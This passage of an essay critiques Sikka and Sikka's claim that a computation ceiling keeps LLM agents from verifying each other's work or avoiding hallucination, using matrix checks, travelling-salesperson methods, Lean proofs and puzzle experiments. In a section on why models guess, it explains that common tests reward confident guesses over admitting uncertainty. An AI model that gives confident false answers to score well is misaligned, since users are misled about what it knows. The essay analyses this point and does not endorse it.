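Matrix multiplication is one of the Sikkas' examples, and in 1977 Rūsiņš Freivalds found a way to check a product without computing it. Suppose A1 multiplies matrices X and Y and reports Z as the product. A2 picks a column r of random zeros and ones. It multiplies Y by r, multiplies X by the result, and compares the answer with Z times r. If Z is correct, the two columns always match.

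For example, let X have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let Y have the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The correct product has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). Suppose A1 reports 51 instead of 50. There are four possible choices of r:

| r | Y · r | X · (Y · r) | Z · r | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | missed |
| (1, 0) | (5, 7) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | missed |
| (0, 1) | (6, 8) | (22, 50) | (22, 51) | caught |
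| (1, 1) | (11, 15) | (41, 93) | (41, 94) | caught |

One trial misses this error half the time, and it misses no wrong product of any size more often than that. Chen (2026) explains why in *Deterministic Verification and Computation of Real Matrix Products*. If Z is wrong, the difference between X · Y and Z has a nonzero entry. When the number in r that multiplies this entry switches from 0 to 1 and the rest of r stays the same, the gap between the two sides of the comparison changes by exactly that entry. The gap can therefore be zero for at most one of the two settings.

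Each trial multiplies an n × n matrix by a column three times, which takes about 3n² multiplications. Twenty independent trials have less than a one-in-a-million chance of missing an error. For n = 1,000, they take at most 60 million multiplications, compared with a billion for the schoolbook method. *A Survey of Interactive Verifiable Computing* (2025) presents a version of the test in which a weaker verifier checks a prover's work, much like the Sikkas' two agents. *Maverick* (2026) applies the test to LLMs, to check the arithmetic when the model runs on someone else's computer.

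The saving matters even for an LLM that writes out all its arithmetic. Multiplying two 50-by-50 matrices this way overflows a million-token context window. One trial of Freivalds' test takes at most 9,850 operations, or about 49,000 tokens at five tokens per operation. Ten trials fit in the window, so A2 could check a product that it has no room to compute. Together, the ten trials miss an error less than once in a thousand times, provided the model makes no mistakes in running them.

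The Sikkas have a point if A2 must be certain. *Matrix Multiplication Verification Using Coding Theory* (2023) explains that about n² steps is essentially the best possible for a randomised check, and leaves open whether a method without randomness could come close. Chen proved that it can't, at least for methods that calculate with exact real numbers. To be right on every input, such a method needs about as many steps as multiplication itself, or n^2.25 with the exponent that OpenAI established in November 2026. A2 needs that many steps only if even a one-in-a-million risk of error is unacceptable.

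### The shortest tour

Sikka and Sikka's main example of a hard check is the travelling salesperson problem. A salesperson has to visit n cities and return home, and A2 has to confirm that A1's route is the shortest. A2 can easily check the route's length, which for 20 cities only takes adding up 20 distances. But it also has to rule out every shorter route, and no known type of proof of this is short in every case. Wayne's objection doesn't refute this example, because the answer is hard to verify.

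The Sikkas greatly overestimate the computation this check requires, however. They write that A2 must compare the route with all (n − 1)!/2 possible routes if it works "without leveraging precomputed bounds, heuristics, or other approximations". For 20 cities that is about 6 × 10¹⁶ routes, which they round up to 10¹⁷. In practice people routinely use bounds and heuristics, so the condition excludes most known methods. Even under this condition the conclusion is wrong, because a method from 1962 uses none of these and still avoids most of the comparisons.

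Richard Bellman, and independently Michael Held and Richard Karp, published the method for finding a shortest tour that is usually called Held–Karp. Suppose a route starts at home, visits Leeds and York in some order, and then reaches Hull. If going through Leeds first is shorter, no shortest tour can begin with York, Leeds and Hull in that order, whatever comes after Hull, so the method discards every tour that does. It stores the shortest path for each set of visited cities and each last city, building up from small sets to large ones. *Traveling Salesman Problem on Graphs with Proportional Independent Set* (Ethan X., 2026) gives the running time as O(n² · 2ⁿ). For 20 cities, n² · 2ⁿ is about 420 million, and the number of routes is roughly 145 million times larger.

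This is also below the paper's own ceiling of N² · d, which is about 11 billion for a 20-city prompt of 1,900 tokens and a model as wide as Llama-3.2-3B. An LLM may not be able to organise that work in a single pass, but an agent can run Held–Karp as a program in seconds. The program need not be taken on trust, since Bortin (2026) published a machine-checked derivation of the method in *Travelling Salesman via dynamic programming*.

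With ten tokens per distance, Held–Karp exceeds the ceiling from 26 cities onward, and it soon becomes impractical for any computer. At a billion steps a second, 60 cities would take about 130,000 years. According to *An Invitation to "Fine-grained Complexity of NP-Complete Problems"* (2026), nobody has found a general method that improves on the 2ⁿ factor, and no method that only adds distances and takes the smaller of two can do so. *Exact Capacitated Vehicle Routing in Base-Two Exponential Time* (2026) still lists the question as open for one-way distances, as part of a broader routing problem.

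People solve much larger cases with the bounds that Sikka and Sikka exclude. Suppose four cities sit at the corners of a square with sides of one kilometre, and each is the centre of a circle with a radius of half a kilometre. The circles touch but don't overlap. Any tour must travel at least half a kilometre inside each circle to reach the city and as much again to leave, so it is at least four kilometres long. The route around the edge of the square is exactly that long, so it is the shortest. The four circles are a certificate that lets a checker confirm this without looking at any other route.

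The solver Concorde computes much stronger bounds and, where they fall short, splits the problem into cases. In 2006 its developers used it to find the shortest tour through 85,900 locations on a computer chip. The computation took more than 136 years of processor time, spread over many machines. In 2009 David Applegate and colleagues published data and a program that certify the result. The number of possible tours has hundreds of thousands of digits, too many to compare one by one.

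Such certificates are not always short. One standard approach starts with loose rules, under which the shortest solution may consist of several separate loops, then adds rules to forbid those loops. Vercesi and Buchanan (2026), in *TSP instances that require exponentially many subtour elimination constraints*, constructed maps on which the number of necessary rules grows exponentially with the number of cities. Concorde's solving time also grows exponentially on their maps in the plane. An A2 that relied on this approach would do well on many delivery routes but fail on some others of the same size.

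### The exponential time hypothesis

Sikka and Sikka write that checking a tour "can require exponential time" and that vehicle routing, bin packing and staff scheduling "often also require exponential time for exact solutions". Nobody had proved this at the time, but many theorists would have accepted it because of a conjecture called the exponential time hypothesis. In October 2026 the conjecture turned out to be false.

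The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, a puzzle with n variables that can each be true or false. It asks whether some assignment meets a list of conditions, each involving three variables, such as "x is true, or y is false, or z is true". Trying every assignment takes 2ⁿ attempts. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed that every method needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case, for some fixed c above zero. If they are right, a better method could reduce the exponent, but the number of steps would still grow exponentially with n. Theorists have used the hypothesis to derive similar minimums for many other problems, including finding large groups of mutual friends and the travelling salesperson problem.

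OpenAI announced its refutation of the exponential time hypothesis on 26 October. Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), in Computational Complexity, gives the new algorithm's running time as 2 to the power of roughly n · log log n / √(log n), up to a constant factor in the exponent. As n grows, this exponent falls below any fixed fraction of n, which the hypothesis ruled out. The algorithm also counts the assignments that work. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) followed a day later, with o(n) standing for anything that grows more slowly than n. An internal Claude model had found the paper's core algorithm on 16 October, with no human input.

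The refutation removes a reason to believe the Sikkas' claim but doesn't show that the claim is false, because, as Fortnow points out, consequences of a false hypothesis may still be true. The new algorithm also doesn't speed up the travelling salesperson problem. Translating a map into 3-SAT creates too many variables, and the best known method still takes roughly 2ⁿ steps. By writing "require", Sikka and Sikka claimed more than anyone can prove. They could safely have written that every known exact method takes exponential time in the worst case.

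No one will schedule flights with the new algorithm either. Szeider calculated from OpenAI's paper, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* (2026), that the algorithm tries every assignment unless the puzzle has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses, a number with more than 39,000 digits. No computer could store such a puzzle. The programs that engineers use for these problems learn from each dead end which combinations to avoid, and Fortnow predicts in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that no version of the new algorithm will beat them.

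The Sikkas' example depends on whether P equals NP, which remains an open question. If P = NP, a polynomial-time method exists for confirming that a tour is the shortest. If P ≠ NP, no such method works in every case, and the cost must eventually exceed N² · d. In early December 2026 Fortnow wrote that he believed P ≠ NP but did not expect to see a proof in his lifetime "by man or machine". A week earlier, after the proof about matrix multiplication, Aaronson had written that he felt for the first time that a proof was not far away. The answer may change little for people who plan routes. Fortnow notes that an algorithm proving P = NP could be too slow to use, and that existing solvers could work well on the problems people care about even if P ≠ NP.

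### Checking programs

Sikka and Sikka's argument is stronger for software, which they consider especially relevant because so many people use LLMs to write it. In model checking, a program explores every state that a design can reach and looks for faults. A controller with 30 on/off switches has about a billion possible states, and one with 100 has about 10³⁰. Engineers call this growth state explosion. If the design has a fault, A1 can give A2 a sequence of steps that leads to it, and A2 can replay them. If the design has no fault, A1 may have no short proof of that to give A2.

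Engineers have found ways to avoid listing the states one by one. A single formula such as "switch 7 is off" can stand for half of them, and by 1990 researchers had used formulas like this to check designs with more than 10²⁰ states. But the formulas can become enormous, and no known method keeps them small for every design.

For programs in general, checking can be harder than the task itself, as the Sikkas claim. Suppose A1's task is to write a program that stops on every input. One line of code is enough. But A2 has to judge whatever program A1 submits, and Alan Turing's 1936 work implies that no general method can decide whether a program will stop. In 1953 Henry Rice proved the same for every other property of what programs compute, except those that all programs have or no program has.

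A single right answer matters because A2 can work it out independently and compare. Endlessly many programs stop, so A2 can't check one by writing its own. This limit doesn't depend on N² · d and applies equally to human reviewers, who deal with it by asking for code they can follow. A2 can similarly reject any program that comes without a proof that it works.

### Proof checkers

Lean, a programming language for mathematics, lets a computer check such proofs. Suppose the theorem is that the sum of two even numbers is even. The author of the proof writes the numbers as 2a and 2b and states that their sum is twice a + b. Lean then only has to confirm that 2a + 2b equals 2(a + b), which follows from a rule of arithmetic. A small core program, the kernel, checks every inference against fixed rules. It doesn't search for ideas, so the amount of computation usually depends on the length of the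 written proof, not on how long the proof took to find. However, some proofs include long calculations that the kernel must repeat.

A formal proof is a certificate, so deciding whether a theorem has a proof of at most a given length is an NP problem. Fortnow observes in *Another Step Towards Optiland* that if P = NP, one could in theory efficiently find a proof of any theorem whose formal proof was not too long. Checking formal proofs is already routine, but no known method is guaranteed to find them efficiently.

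A proof can be far larger than a context window. Levent Alpöge used Anthropic models to prove the generalised Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that the proof is 17.4 million lines of Lean long. At ten tokens per line, it would fill a million-token window 174 times. An LLM in the role of A2 can't read the proof all at once, but it can run Lean on it and read the result. Teams of agents have produced other long proofs that Lean has checked.

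Sikka and Sikka might accept this, since one of the remedies they cite, AlphaGeometry2, combines a language model with a program that derives geometric facts by strict rules. If they do, it is misleading to say that agents in general can't verify each other's work, because the checking agent can use the same kind of tool.

Someone still has to check that the formal statement means what people think it means. Bill Gasarch, in Computational Complexity's *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* (2026), considers this a bigger worry than bugs in Lean, because Lean may correctly verify a proof of the wrong theorem. Szeider checked the Lean statement for OpenAI's refutation of the exponential time hypothesis and found that it correctly expresses the intended result, with a slightly weaker running time than in the written paper. A statement is usually much shorter than its proof, so a person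 can often read it closely even when the proof is far too long for that.

Harmonic has built a business on this approach. Its system, Aristotle, writes solutions in Lean, and in 2025 it produced verified solutions to five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad. In his Wired column, Levy contrasted the Sikkas' view with that of Harmonic's co-founder Tudor Achim. Achim agreed that LLMs will always hallucinate. He thought hallucination was necessary, because a model's guesses, though usually wrong, may sometimes contain an idea no human has had, and a checker can reject the rest. He also thought most models were already intelligent enough to plan a trip.

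Levy noted that Harmonic's method doesn't extend to work such as history essays, which nobody can verify mathematically. The same is true of much of what the Sikkas want agents to do. Lean can prove that a payment program never charges a card twice, if someone has stated that requirement precisely, but it can't prove that a hotel is quiet or that a tax client remembered every source of income. To check those things, A2 has to read reviews or ask the client. That takes very little computation, so if A2 gets them wrong, the N² · d ceiling can't be the reason.

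## Whether the ceiling explains hallucination

Sikka and Sikka use the word "hallucination" in two senses. In their introduction it has roughly its ordinary meaning, information that is "spurious, factually incorrect or nonsensical". In their closing discussion they widen it to include any response to a task that needs more computation than the ceiling allows, even a response that "may accidentally be correct". They write that they mentioned this earlier, but the paper doesn't mention it before that passage.

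Hallucinations in the ordinary sense include invented titles, dates and court cases. The ceiling does not explain these, since stating the correct fact takes very little computation. It is more likely to explain wrong answers to hard calculations, though models often fail at calculations that need far less computation than the ceiling allows.

### What the wider meaning does to the theorem

Under the wider meaning, a model can hallucinate while giving a correct answer, so "will unavoidably hallucinate" in Theorem 1 no longer implies that the model will be wrong. Suppose a prompt describes a large Petri net and asks whether it can reach a certain target, and the model correctly answers "yes". The answer still counts as a hallucination because the model did not do the computation. This makes the theorem close to a tautology, that a model has not performed a computation it can't perform. Nobody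 could test it by checking answers, because a model that got 99 of 100 such questions right would still have hallucinated on all of them.

The Sikkas' concern is reasonable, because a lucky answer gives the user no reason to trust the next one. But a model can also be right without doing the computation if it learned the answer in training. For example, published papers now give the length of the 85,900-location tour that Concorde found, and a model that repeats the figure from its training data is right for a good reason. It is also unclear how the wider meaning applies to a model that truthfully replies that the task is too big for it.

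### A dissertation title

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked three chatbots, none of which searched the web, for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation. The correct answer is *Probabilistic and On-Line Methods in Machine Learning* (Carnegie Mellon University, 2001). ChatGPT gave "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning" and the year 2002. DeepSeek gave an invented title about algebraic methods and named Harvard as the university, and Llama gave one about learning and playing games and named MIT.

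A program with a table of authors and titles could find the right title with one lookup. Even a small model performs billions of operations for each new token, and writing a false title takes about as much computation as writing the true one, so a shortage of operations can't explain the error.

The Sikkas could object that finding a fact among billions of weights is harder than looking it up in a table, and some evidence supports this. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it after reading the text that leads up to it in the article. The strongest models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had stored 95–98% of the facts, but without intermediate tokens they could not reliably recall 25–33%. With intermediate tokens, models recalled 40–65% of the stored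 facts that they could not recall directly. *Thinking to Recall* (2026) attributes part of this benefit to the extra computation, regardless of the tokens' content, and part to related facts that the model generates before answering.

More computation can therefore help with recall, but this doesn't make N² · d the cause of the failure. Calderon and colleagues also asked their questions in reverse, for example which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club instead of where Oasis played its first gig. The two questions are about equally long, so a model performs about the same number of operations on each, but models did worse on the reversed ones. When models could choose from several answers, they no longer did worse on the reversed questions. How the model stored the fact in training seems a more likely explanation than the amount of arithmetic.

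### Facts that appear only once

In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) gave a statistical explanation of hallucination that involves no limit on computation. The explanation concerns arbitrary facts, such as what someone had for lunch last Tuesday. No rule determines these facts, so a model can't work out the ones it hasn't seen.

Suppose the training text contains 1,000 reports of lunches, and 200 describe a lunch that appears nowhere else. By an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing, about 20% of further reports will also describe new lunches. A model that predicts text well should therefore give about 20% of its probability to lunches it has not seen. This match between probability and frequency is called calibration. A weather forecaster is calibrated if, for example, rain falls on about 30% of the days with a 30% forecast. But the model can't distinguish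 the unseen lunches that happened from the far more numerous ones that didn't. When it generates reports, about 20% will describe unseen lunches, and nearly all of those will be false.

The proof assumes training text without errors, at most one fact per document and no prompt. It also assumes that no unseen fact is much likelier than the others. Kalai and colleagues extended the result to models that receive a question and may answer "I don't know". With a probability of at least 99%, the share of wrong answers is at least

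s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln m)/√m − δ.

Here m is the number of training examples, and s is the share whose question appears with an answer exactly once. E is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question, and δ measures how miscalibrated the model is. For birthdays, E is 364. If s is 20%, m is a billion and δ is zero, the model gets at least about 19% of birthdays wrong. The bound holds for every learning method, however much computation it uses.

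It also suggests that a less calibrated model could make fewer errors. *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) reports an experiment in which making a model less calibrated, by shifting its probability towards facts it had learned well, reduced hallucination.

However, the bound may not cover the dissertation title. Kalai and Vempala point out that a publication's title usually appears in several places, such as CVs and online indexes, so there is no statistical reason for a model to get it wrong. They suggest that the model may lack the capacity to store so many titles. Another possibility is that the model stored the title but failed to recall it.

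### Why models guess

A model that lacks a fact could still say so. Kalai and colleagues argue that the way developers grade models discourages this. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A random guess at a birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of being right, so on average it scores slightly higher than "I don't know". Of ten widely used tests that Kalai and colleagues reviewed, only one gave any credit for expressing uncertainty.

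OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary of the paper, compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions:

| Model | Declined to answer | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 1% | 24% | 75% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 52% | 22% | 26% |

The newer model made about a third as many errors without getting more questions right. It did this by declining to answer more often, which required no new knowledge. Similarly, grading can explain why the three chatbots confidently named a dissertation instead of declining to answer, but it can't explain why they lacked the right title.

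### Errors that no program can avoid

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, proved that every LLM hallucinates on some questions, whatever its design or training. They assume that each question has one correct answer, which some program can compute, and they count any other output as a hallucination. Sikka and Sikka cite this paper when they introduce the word "hallucination".

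Their proof applies the diagonal argument behind the time hierarchy theorem to a numbered list of models at every stage of training. They define the correct answer to each numbered question as one that no model up to that number outputs. Model 5 is therefore wrong on question 5 and every later question, so it makes infinitely many errors.

Xu and colleagues' proof holds for slow models as well as fast ones, so it doesn't depend on a computation ceiling. It also doesn't explain the error about the title of Kalai's dissertation. The proof defines the correct answers to differ from the models' outputs, whereas the title is a fixed piece of text that a one-line program can print.

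A model can also be wrong on infinitely many questions and still rarely make an error in use. Suppose users ask question 1 half the time, question 2 a quarter of the time, and so on. If a model is wrong on every question after the twentieth, users will see an error less than once in a million questions. Suzuki and colleagues build on this point in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, proving that enough good training data can make the probability of a hallucination as small as one likes, even though Xu and colleagues' result still holds.

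The proof by Suzuki and colleagues uses a program that memorises every question and answer in its training data. The proof assumes that the training answers are all acceptable and that users' questions follow the same distribution as the training questions. The program needs far more data than is practical, because it must have seen nearly every string up to the length users commonly write. With 26 letters and a space, there are about 4 × 10²⁸ possible strings of 20 characters. Suzuki and colleagues offer the proof only as a rebuttal to the diagonal argument. They conclude that hallucinations in practice come from the data or the algorithm, and they include computational complexity among the possible problems with the algorithm, which leaves room for an explanation like the Sikkas'.

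*Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang, 2026) similarly distinguishes the number of errors from their frequency. In its setting, an algorithm sees examples from an unknown language and has to produce new strings that belong to it. For some collections of languages, every algorithm will in some cases keep making errors forever, but the share of errors can shrink towards zero. For others, the share can't fall below a fixed level. These collections contain too many languages to number one by one, and the results place no limit on the algorithm's running time, so they have little bearing on the ceiling.

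### When computation is the problem

The Sikkas' explanation fits a long multiplication answered without working better than it fits a dissertation title. Kalai and Vempala's bound does not apply to multiplication, because arithmetic follows rules that a model can learn. They add that many people would call a wrong product an arithmetic error rather than a hallucination. A model that has to give the product at once normally starts with the leading digit, which can depend on carries from every column to its right, so it has to do much of the calculation in one pass.

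Multiplying two 20-digit numbers by the schoolbook method takes 400 products of single digits, and a pass performs billions of operations, so the number of operations is not the obstacle even here. *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (2025) traces the failure to multiply to training. In the product of two four-digit numbers, the fourth digit from the right depends on four products of digits and on the carries from three other columns. The model did not learn such long-range dependencies with standard training. A model did learn them with implicit chain of thought, in which the developer gradually removes the written intermediate steps during training.

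Xu and colleagues also found failures far below the ceiling. Eighteen months before the Sikkas' paper, they had identified listing strings as a task LLMs must eventually fail. They asked five models to list every string of a given length made from the letters a and b. The two versions of GPT-4 listed all 64 strings of length six, but neither listed all 128 strings of length seven in three attempts. That list has only 896 letters, a small part of either model's context window.

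Kalai and colleagues describe a case in which a lack of computation does lead to hallucination. A prompt contains an encrypted message and asks for the original text, and every such question in the training data comes with an answer. A model that has no key and can't break the cipher can only guess. If it is calibrated, it will answer anyway, and with 128-bit messages it will almost always be wrong.

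The cipher example supports the Sikkas' claim about hallucination more strongly than Theorem 1 does, because the answers are false in the ordinary sense and the model fails on nearly every message, not just on some unspecified inputs. The example assumes that the cipher is secure, which nobody has proved for the ciphers in everyday use. Kalai and colleagues list computational hardness as one of several causes of hallucination, along with errors in the training data and prompts unlike those in training.

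### What would help

The explanations differ in which failures they cover and which remedies they support.

| Explanation | Failures it covers | Declining to answer | More computation | Outside lookup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computation ceiling | Tasks that need more operations than the model performs | Prevents false answers | Helps up to the new limit | Helps if someone has already computed the result |
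| Facts seen once | Arbitrary facts that are rare in the training text | Prevents false answers | Can't supply a missing fact | Helps if a source contains the fact |
| Grading | Confident guesses of any kind | Works if tests stop penalising it | Leaves fewer questions to guess | Leaves fewer questions to guess |
| Diagonal argument | Some questions for every program | Prevents false answers | Doesn't remove the errors | Can help, since the theorem no longer applies |

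Sikka and Sikka do not discuss declining to answer, although it would prevent hallucination in the ordinary sense even on tasks above their ceiling. OpenAI argues that a model needs much less computation to judge its own confidence than to be accurate. To decline a request for every string of 100 letters, for example, a model only has to recognize that 2¹⁰⁰ is enormous. Kalai and colleagues propose that test instructions specify a penalty for wrong answers. If a wrong answer loses nine points and a right one earns one, guessing raises the expected score only when the model is more than 90% confident. But a cautious model leaves many questions unanswered, as gpt-5-thinking-mini did with half of SimpleQA.

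More computation can also correct errors that the ceiling did not cause. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", and it answered 2 or 3 each time. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spelled out the word letter by letter and correctly counted one. Counting letters in an eight-letter word takes very little computation, but a model receives the word as a few tokens, such as "EEP" and "SEE", rather than separate letters.

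Looking up Kalai's dissertation in a library catalogue would answer the question. Kalai and Vempala note that a database of facts can help even if it contains nothing beyond the training text, because the model no longer has to recall the facts from its weights. But a lookup won't count letters or multiply new numbers, and a model that finds nothing may still guess. Kalai and colleagues describe a simple system that avoids all these errors. It combines a database of questions and answers with a calculator and replies "I don't know" to everything else. It would never hallucinate in the ordinary sense, but it would also reply "I don't know" to most of what people ask a chatbot.

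## Experiments on long tasks and on agents with tools

Sikka and Sikka did not test whether LLMs fail on tasks above their ceiling. Their evidence about reasoning models comes from *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), in which Apple researchers gave models larger and larger puzzles until accuracy fell to zero. But the models began to fail on puzzles that take at most a few hundred simple moves, which is far less computation than the ceiling allows. Later experiments suggest that models make small errors that ruin a long solution, and that an agent can avoid most of them by splitting up the task or running a program.

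### The puzzles in the Apple study

The Sikkas mention one of Apple's four puzzles, the Tower of Hanoi. It has three pegs and n disks of different sizes, which start stacked on the first peg with the largest at the bottom. The player has to get the whole stack onto the third peg, moving one disk at a time and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The largest disk can't move to the third peg until all the others are on the middle peg, and the others must then move again, onto the largest. Each extra disk therefore doubles the minimum number of moves and adds one. The shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 7 for three disks, 255 for eight and 1,048,575 for twenty.

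In the other puzzles, the model has to swap two groups of checkers, take pairs of people across a river or rearrange stacks of blocks. Shojaee and colleagues tested several reasoning models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, and compared the first two with counterparts that answer without a long reasoning text. The models couldn't use tools and had to write out every move, which a simulator then checked. Claude and DeepSeek could write up to 64,000 tokens. Each model made 25 attempts at each puzzle size.

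On the smallest puzzles, the models without reasoning did as well as the reasoning models or better. The reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles, and beyond a certain size both kinds got almost nothing right. On the Tower of Hanoi, the reasoning models' accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight disks. The number of intermediate tokens grew with puzzle size at first but began to shrink near the point of collapse, even though the models were mostly well below their token limit. Giving the models the solution method in the prompt did not improve the results.

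Sikka and Sikka write that the Tower of Hanoi "inherently requires an exponential time computation". Writing out the moves does take exponential time, since n disks require 2ⁿ − 1 moves, but this doesn't explain a failure at eight disks. For a prompt of 500 tokens and a model as wide as Llama-3.2-3B, the paper's ceiling is 768 million operations, and the number of moves doesn't exceed that until there are 30 disks. Each move is also easy to find. With an even number of disks, the solver moves the smallest disk to the next peg (from the third back to the first), then makes the only legal move that doesn't involve the smallest disk, and repeats these two steps until the stack is complete.

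The amount of computation also doesn't predict which puzzles are hard for a model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always solved the Tower of Hanoi with five disks, which takes 31 moves, but it couldn't solve a river-crossing puzzle with three pairs of people, which takes 11. Shojaee and colleagues think the model may have seen few river puzzles of that size in training.

### Output limits and unsolvable puzzles

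Lawsen (2025) published a widely shared reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, written mostly by Claude Opus, an Anthropic model. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, Lawsen later said that the reply was a joke full of errors, but one of its objections was correct. Apple's river puzzles with six or more pairs have no solution if the boat holds only three people, and the models had received a score of zero on them. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) makes the same criticism. In a revised version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues dropped these puzzles and pointed out that most models had already failed with three pairs.

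Lawsen also objected that the list of moves becomes too long to write. At about ten tokens per move, the solution takes roughly 41,000 tokens for 12 disks and 82,000 for 13, so only the first fits within the 64,000-token limit. Shojaee and colleagues removed the puzzles with more than 12 disks, but this doesn't affect the collapse at seven or eight disks, and Lawsen concedes that most models failed well before they reached the limit. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) reports a Tower of Hanoi test with a 30,000-token limit in which no model's answer was cut off.

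Lawsen's revised explanation is that models cut long answers short before they have to. In one example, a model wrote that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". This may partly explain why the number of intermediate tokens fell, but it can't explain illegal moves early in a solution. The first error typically came around move 40 of 255 with eight disks, and within the first 100 or so of 1,023 moves with ten.

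The pattern persists in newer models. In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) tested six models on nine puzzles, including the Tower of Hanoi, Sudoku and Rubik's Cube. The models included Gemini 3 Pro Preview and GPT-5 Pro, which are much newer than the ones Apple used but already have successors. Accuracy was high on small puzzles but dropped abruptly as the puzzles grew, often by more than 50%. Utsho and colleagues take this as a sign that the models rely on brittle shortcuts, because they would expect a model that follows a method to get worse gradually. But a model that follows the right method and occasionally slips can also show a sudden drop.

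### Small errors over many steps

Suppose a model gets each step right 99.9% of the time and its errors are independent. It will complete ten steps without an error 99% of the time. For 1,000 steps the chance is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%, and for 10,000 it is less than 1 in 20,000. In the Tower of Hanoi, the number of moves roughly doubles with each added disk, so the success rate falls steeply. The same model would solve the puzzle 77% of the time with eight disks, 36% with ten and less than 2% with twelve, even though its accuracy on each move stays the same.

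A model that makes occasional slips will usually get a step right on a second attempt, so comparing several attempts will reveal most of the errors. But if a step needs more operations than the model performs, the model will tend to get it wrong however often it tries.

Apple's results suggest that the assumption of independent errors is too simple. If Claude made its first error around move 40 on average, and the error rate were the same for every puzzle, it would complete the 31 moves of the five-disk puzzle less than half the time. But it solved that puzzle almost every time.

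Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, offer an explanation that fits better. When the model compares a token with many similar ones, each comparison is slightly inaccurate. These inaccuracies add up as the task gets longer, but they change the output only once their total crosses a threshold. The resulting formula has two adjustable numbers. One is a noise rate, r, and the other is q, which roughly counts the wrong tokens that could plausibly take the place of the right one. For q = 2 the formula simplifies to

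accuracy = 1 − e^(−1/(r · c²)),

where c is the length of the task. The table compares this with independent errors. In both columns the error rate is set so that the model succeeds half the time on a task of length 100.

| Length of the task | Accuracy with independent errors | Accuracy with errors that add up to a threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 84% | over 99.9% |
| 50 | 71% | 94% |
| 100 | 50% | 50% |
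| 200 | 25% | 16% |
| 400 | 6% | 4% |

Each row doubles the length, much as adding a disk does. In the last column, accuracy is nearly perfect at first, then falls from 94% to 16% in two rows. On a graph this would look like a collapse, though the model does not change at any particular length.

Raju and Netrapalli tested the formula with about 200,000 prompts on Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. The eight tasks included reversing lists and repeatedly applying a simple calculation. The formula fitted most of the results well but failed completely in one case, which they attribute to additional effects. A formula that assumes independent errors fitted poorly. They present their account as an alternative to the idea that reasoning collapses.

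This is a limit of transformers too, and it gets worse as tasks get longer, so Sikka and Sikka could claim some support from it. But the cause is imprecision, since a model with slightly better weights would make fewer errors with the same number of operations.

### A million moves without an error

If small errors are the problem, catching them at every step should help. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) did this for the 20-disk Tower of Hanoi. They used GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model that doesn't write out long reasoning before it answers.

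Their system makes a fresh request to the model for every move. The prompt contains the solution method, the current position of the disks and the previous move, and the model replies with the next move and the new position. An ordinary program passes that position on to the next request, so the model doesn't need the full history of moves. For each move, the system collects replies until one answer has three more votes than any other. It throws away replies that are longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format, because these are more likely to be wrong. The system got all 1,048,575 moves right.

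The effect of the voting is easy to calculate. Suppose a single reply is right with probability p, and all the wrong replies agree with each other, which is the worst case. The first answer to get k votes ahead is then right with probability

pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ).

Meyerson and colleagues measured error rates of about one in a thousand for short replies. For p = 99.9%, the formula gives the following chances for the 20-disk puzzle.

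| Required lead in votes | Chance of an error in one move | Chance of solving the whole puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 | less than 1 in 10⁴⁵⁵ |
| 2 | about 1 in a million | 35% |
| 3 | about 1 in a billion | 99.9% |

The calculation assumes that errors in different replies to the same prompt are independent. If the model usually made the same error at some step, that error would win the vote. Such repeated errors seem to have been rare, since in two trial runs on 10,000 sampled steps the model got no step wrong both times. But a few steps were much harder than the rest, and one needed 18 rounds.

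Sikka and Sikka use the Tower of Hanoi as an example of a problem that is too complex for reasoning models, but here a small non-reasoning model worked out every move without a tool calculating any of them. The system also avoided the token-budget problem they raise. At ten tokens per move, the list of moves alone takes about ten million tokens, ten times what a million-token context window holds, but each request has its own window. Each request also adds computation, so the result is compatible with a version of the argument that counts all the operations a system performs.

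The researchers supplied the method and divided the task into steps, so the experiment doesn't show whether a model could have done either itself. Exponential growth also remains a problem for any system that has to write out the moves, since 40 disks take about a million times as many moves as 20.

### Leaving the work to a program

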